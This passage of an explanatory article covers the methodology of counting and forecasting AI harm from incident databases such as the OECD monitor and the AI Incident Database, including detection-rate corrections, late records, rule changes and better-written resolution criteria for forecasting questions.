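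| Add harms found through governance events, by event date | 230 | 250 | +9% |
| Allow for records still to come | 242 | 313 | +29% |
| Allow for a 10% rise in the detection rate | 242 | 284 | +17% |
| Allow for a 40% rise in exposure | 242 | 203 | −16% |

The last two rows show how many harm events year 2 would have had, first with year 1's detection rate and then with year 1's exposure as well.

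The corrections move the trend in both directions. Sorting and linking cut growth from 50% to 9%, and the allowance for late records then more than tripled that figure. An analyst who expected little change might stop at 9%, and one who expected a surge might skip the linking. Deciding on the full list of corrections before seeing any results guards against both.

The detection rate is the weakest input, because the database contains no information about the harms it missed. If detection had risen by 30% instead of 10%, the number of harm events would have been flat. The assumed completeness of year 2 matters too:

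| Growth in harm events (invented data) | Detection unchanged | Detection up 10% | Detection up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 is 90% complete | +15% | +4% | −12% |
| Year 2 is 80% complete | +29% | +17% | −1% |
| Year 2 is 70% complete | +48% | +34% | +13% |

Two analysts could agree on every record in the database and still disagree about whether harm rose or fell. Publishing the whole grid lets readers see which assumption the conclusion depends on. In this example, the conclusion about the rate is more secure than the one about the count, because harm per use fell in eight of the nine cases when exposure was assumed to grow 40%. That result depends on the 40% being right, and for chatbots the growth in exposure may be as uncertain as the growth in detection.

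### Forecasting each series separately

The simplest forecast for year 3 extends the total's 50% growth, which gives 675 records. Extending each class at its own rate gives a different answer:

| Kind of record (invented data) | Year 2 | Growth from year 1 | Year 3 if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 240 | 20% | 288 |
| Near misses and hazards | 70 | 75% | 123 |
| Governance events | 140 | 133% | 327 |
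| Sum of the three | 450 | 50% | 737 |

The sum is higher because the fastest-growing class now has more weight. Neither number is a good forecast, since a single verdict might explain why governance events more than doubled. But with separate series, the forecaster can at least ask what drives each one. A forecast of new laws, for example, depends partly on when legislatures meet and who controls them, which has little bearing on the number of harm events.

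For harm, the forecaster might assume that use grows by another 40% in year 3 and that harm per use falls by another 16%, so harm events again increase by 17%. The number recorded in the database also depends on detection. If detection stops improving, the first count for year 3 will be about 293 harm events, up from 250. If detection improves by another 10%, the count will be about 323. Both figures assume that editors work at the same speed as before.

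Uncertain corrections should enter the forecast as ranges. A common method is to draw a random value for each input from its range, calculate the result, repeat this thousands of times and report the interval that contains, say, 90% of the results. But the inputs are often related. A burst of press interest can raise the detection rate and also bring in records sooner, so the latest year is more complete than usual. Both changes lower the corrected growth, as in the top right cell of the grid. Drawing the two inputs independently would produce such combinations too rarely and make the interval too narrow.

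Chance adds more uncertainty. Even with perfect corrections, a year in which 250 independent harm events are expected could easily have 220 or 280. The gap between 230 and 250 in the worked example is well within what chance could produce.

A forecaster can test the method on past years, but only with the data available at the time. Today's version of a database contains records for 2024 that were added after that year ended, and using them would make the method look better than it was. Forecasters therefore need a series of dated backups. Atherton and McGregor advise anyone who audits the AI Incident Database from a backup to record its date.

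### Breaks in the rules

A forecaster should estimate growth rates from periods with the same inclusion rules and add a term to the model for any change in those rules. If the old and new rules are both available, the forecaster can apply them to the same few months of news. If 90 records qualify under the new rules for every 100 that qualify under the old ones, the forecaster should multiply a forecast based on the old series by 0.9.

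The OECD monitor may have had such a break in the second half of 2026. At the end of June, its hazards included a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools notice people in trouble, and an app that Mexican students had built to predict forest fires. The OECD page's explanation for labelling the app a hazard was that it could plausibly lead to "preventing an AI Incident". By October the software was using a "Beneficial Use" class, which seems designed for this kind of entry. If the monitor no longer counts such entries as hazards, the number of hazards will fall or grow more slowly, even though nothing has become less dangerous.

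The AI Incident Database's October 2026 guide could instead raise the 2027 total, even with no additional harm, if it leads editors to record both a campaign and its individual events more often.

### A threshold for the largest harms

A few events can account for most of the damage. If 249 of year 2's 250 harm events cost $100,000 each and the other cost $500 million, that one event caused 95% of the losses. Future total losses would then depend mainly on whether another event of that size occurs, and the trend in the 249 smaller events would be of little help in predicting that. It makes sense to forecast large events separately, as the probability of at least one event above a stated threshold.

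Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) takes this approach. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 35% among the general public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives only a rough estimate of the chance by 2035, about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

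An event that kills 50 people will almost certainly reach the news, so the detection rate matters much less than it does for small harms. People may still disagree about whether AI caused it. A threshold of 50 deaths would also exclude a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody. Because such deadly events are rare, several years could pass without one while smaller injuries multiplied. Using two or three thresholds, such as any injury, any hospital stay and 50 deaths, works better than using one.

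The threshold should apply to harm that occurred. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* counts incidents affecting more than 1,000 and more than 1 million people, but its charts include people "either harmed or exposed to risk". It reports a dramatic increase in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk. A flaw in a popular product could expose that many people to risk without hurting anyone.

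The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about governance separately from harm in its survey. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet the question's criteria because the models had already been released. If the question had asked more vaguely about governments "restricting AI", people could have disagreed about whether the suspension counted.

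### A question about a count

Forecasting platforms publish resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer to each question. Many questions on AI incidents use a database's total because anyone can look it up. Their answers therefore depend on the database's editors, software and rules as well as on harm.

The healthcare question on Good Judgment Open asked how many incidents and hazards would "occur" from February to May 2026. After the period ended, the answer would be read from the OECD monitor's chart by hovering a cursor over each month. As background, the question gave the totals for the same four months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103).

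These criteria have several weaknesses:

- Hazards count as much as deaths. OECD's *Potential Risks of AI Chatbots in Medical Patient Management Highlighted* (2026) is an entry about chatbots that researchers had tested only on simulated patients. It is from June, just after the question's period, but a similar entry from May would have added one to the total.
- "Occur" suggests the date of the harm, but the monitor generally dates events by their news coverage. An injury from 2023 that first made the news in March 2026 would probably count.
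- The chart is live and the question has no export date. Somebody who reads it in early June may get a different total from somebody who reads it in August, and a difference of one record can change the winning answer.
- The 2024 figure comes from before the monitor's change of method that November, and the 2025 figure from after it. The 75% rise between them may be partly due to the new method, and the relabeling of older records could still change the 59.

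If the 75% growth had continued, the 2026 total would have been about 180. The crowd gave a 2% chance to a total of 165 or more, and 72.5% to a total between 105 and 134. This was an early forecast, since each of the five possible answers had been at 20% a day before. The forecasters may have expected harm to grow more slowly or may have distrusted the base rate, but their answers don't show which.

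Some questions that use official data have a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute survey included one on cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Part of any increase could come from victims becoming more willing to report their losses.

A question about a count is still worth asking when someone needs the count itself, for example to staff a database or plan for press inquiries. It also has a clear answer within days, but it is a mistake to read that answer as a forecast of harm.

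### Export dates and late discoveries

The AI Incident Database's total for 2023 shows how much an export date can matter. Surfshark (2024), a privacy software company, downloaded the data on January 16, 2024, and counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023. It took the lower numbers late in the year as a sign that companies were starting to prevent incidents.

The four quarters add up to 123 incidents, which matches the total in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). That total later rose to 149. The 26 late additions are nearly twice the third-quarter count. Even if all of them belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first, so some decline may have been real. But if most of the late additions were for recent months, Surfshark's figures exaggerated the decline. A decline in reported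 incidents also would not show that companies had caused it.

A question on whether the AI Incident Database had more than 130 incidents for 2023 would have resolved "no" in January 2024 and "yes" a year later. The database's *Apps and Summaries* tells users not to treat it as "a static data product". Totals can also fall, because editors merge duplicate records.

Late discoveries cause trouble even for a question about a single large event. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* asks about an incident in 2026 that causes more than $100 million in damage, excluding misuse by humans. Traders on the site at one point put the chance at 22%. The question also requires that somebody publicly document the incident by December 31, 2026. If an AI system causes the damage in November and the company discloses it in February, the answer is "no" even though the harm occurred in time.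 One commenter asked about incidents from earlier in 2026 that might come to light later. The reply was that any incident in 2026 counts, with no mention of the deadline.

The same criteria accept court documents as a source but don't say whether a plaintiff's own estimate of the damage is enough. They also include economic harm from "market disruptions", which could cover a fall in share prices. Such a fall can be enormous even if no AI system malfunctions. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a review of questions on Manifold and another platform, Metaculus, considers whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular would count as a disaster, and reports that all but two of the questions explicitly rule it out.

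### The healthcare question, rewritten

A version of the Good Judgment Open question aimed at harm could read: "How many distinct harm events involving AI in healthcare occurred from February 1 through May 31, 2027, according to OECD records exported on November 30, 2027?" The resolution criteria would need to fix these terms:

| Term | Original | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Incidents and hazards | Harm events only. Near misses, hazards and governance events do not count. Harms that only a party to a dispute alleges go into a separate total. |
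| Unit | One record in the monitor | One harm event, however many records describe it |
| Date rule | The month on the chart | The day the harm first occurred. If the sources cannot place it within the period, it does not count. |
| Records to search | Healthcare records from the four months | All healthcare records in the export dated February 1, 2027, or later, including those about lawsuits |
| Export date | None | November 30, 2027, at 23:59 UTC. The platform publishes the exported file. |
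| Later additions | Not addressed | Harms that enter the monitor by the export date count. Later additions, mergers and deletions do not change the answer. |
| Who decides | Anyone who reads the chart | Two coders who apply a published codebook, with a third to settle disagreements |

The criteria should also cover what happens if the OECD changes its method before the question resolves. The simplest rule is to resolve the question on the exported file anyway. With the codebook, changes in how the monitor labels its records would not affect the count, but changes in which stories it includes could, so forecasters would have to allow for those.

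The old base rates would no longer apply, because the counts of 59 and 103 mix harm events with governance events. The platform could produce a new base rate by running the same procedure on February to May 2026 and ignoring any record dated after November 30, 2026. That cutoff would give both periods the same amount of time for late records to arrive.

The rewritten question costs more to resolve and takes six months longer. It would still miss many harms, because none would have more than 302 days to appear. Allmendinger and colleagues found that a quarter of incidents took 485 days or more. A later export date would catch more of them but make forecasters wait longer. The answer would also still depend on the detection rate, as with any question that relies on news. To remove that dependence, a platform would need a different source, such as a repeated survey of patients or an audit of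 hospital records.

### Checklist

1. Choose the quantity: harm events, harm per use or total severity.
2. Count harm events, near misses, hazards and governance events separately.
3. Link each follow-up event to its harm, and count the harm when it happened.
4. Compare counts of the same age, or correct every year for missing records.
5. Show the result for several detection rates, including one that would erase the trend.
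6. Measure exposure in a way that fits how the harm occurs.
7. Mark every change of rules, and do not calculate growth across it.
8. Forecast the largest harms separately, with a threshold for harm that occurred.
9. In a forecasting question, fix the event type, the date rule, the export date and the treatment of later additions.
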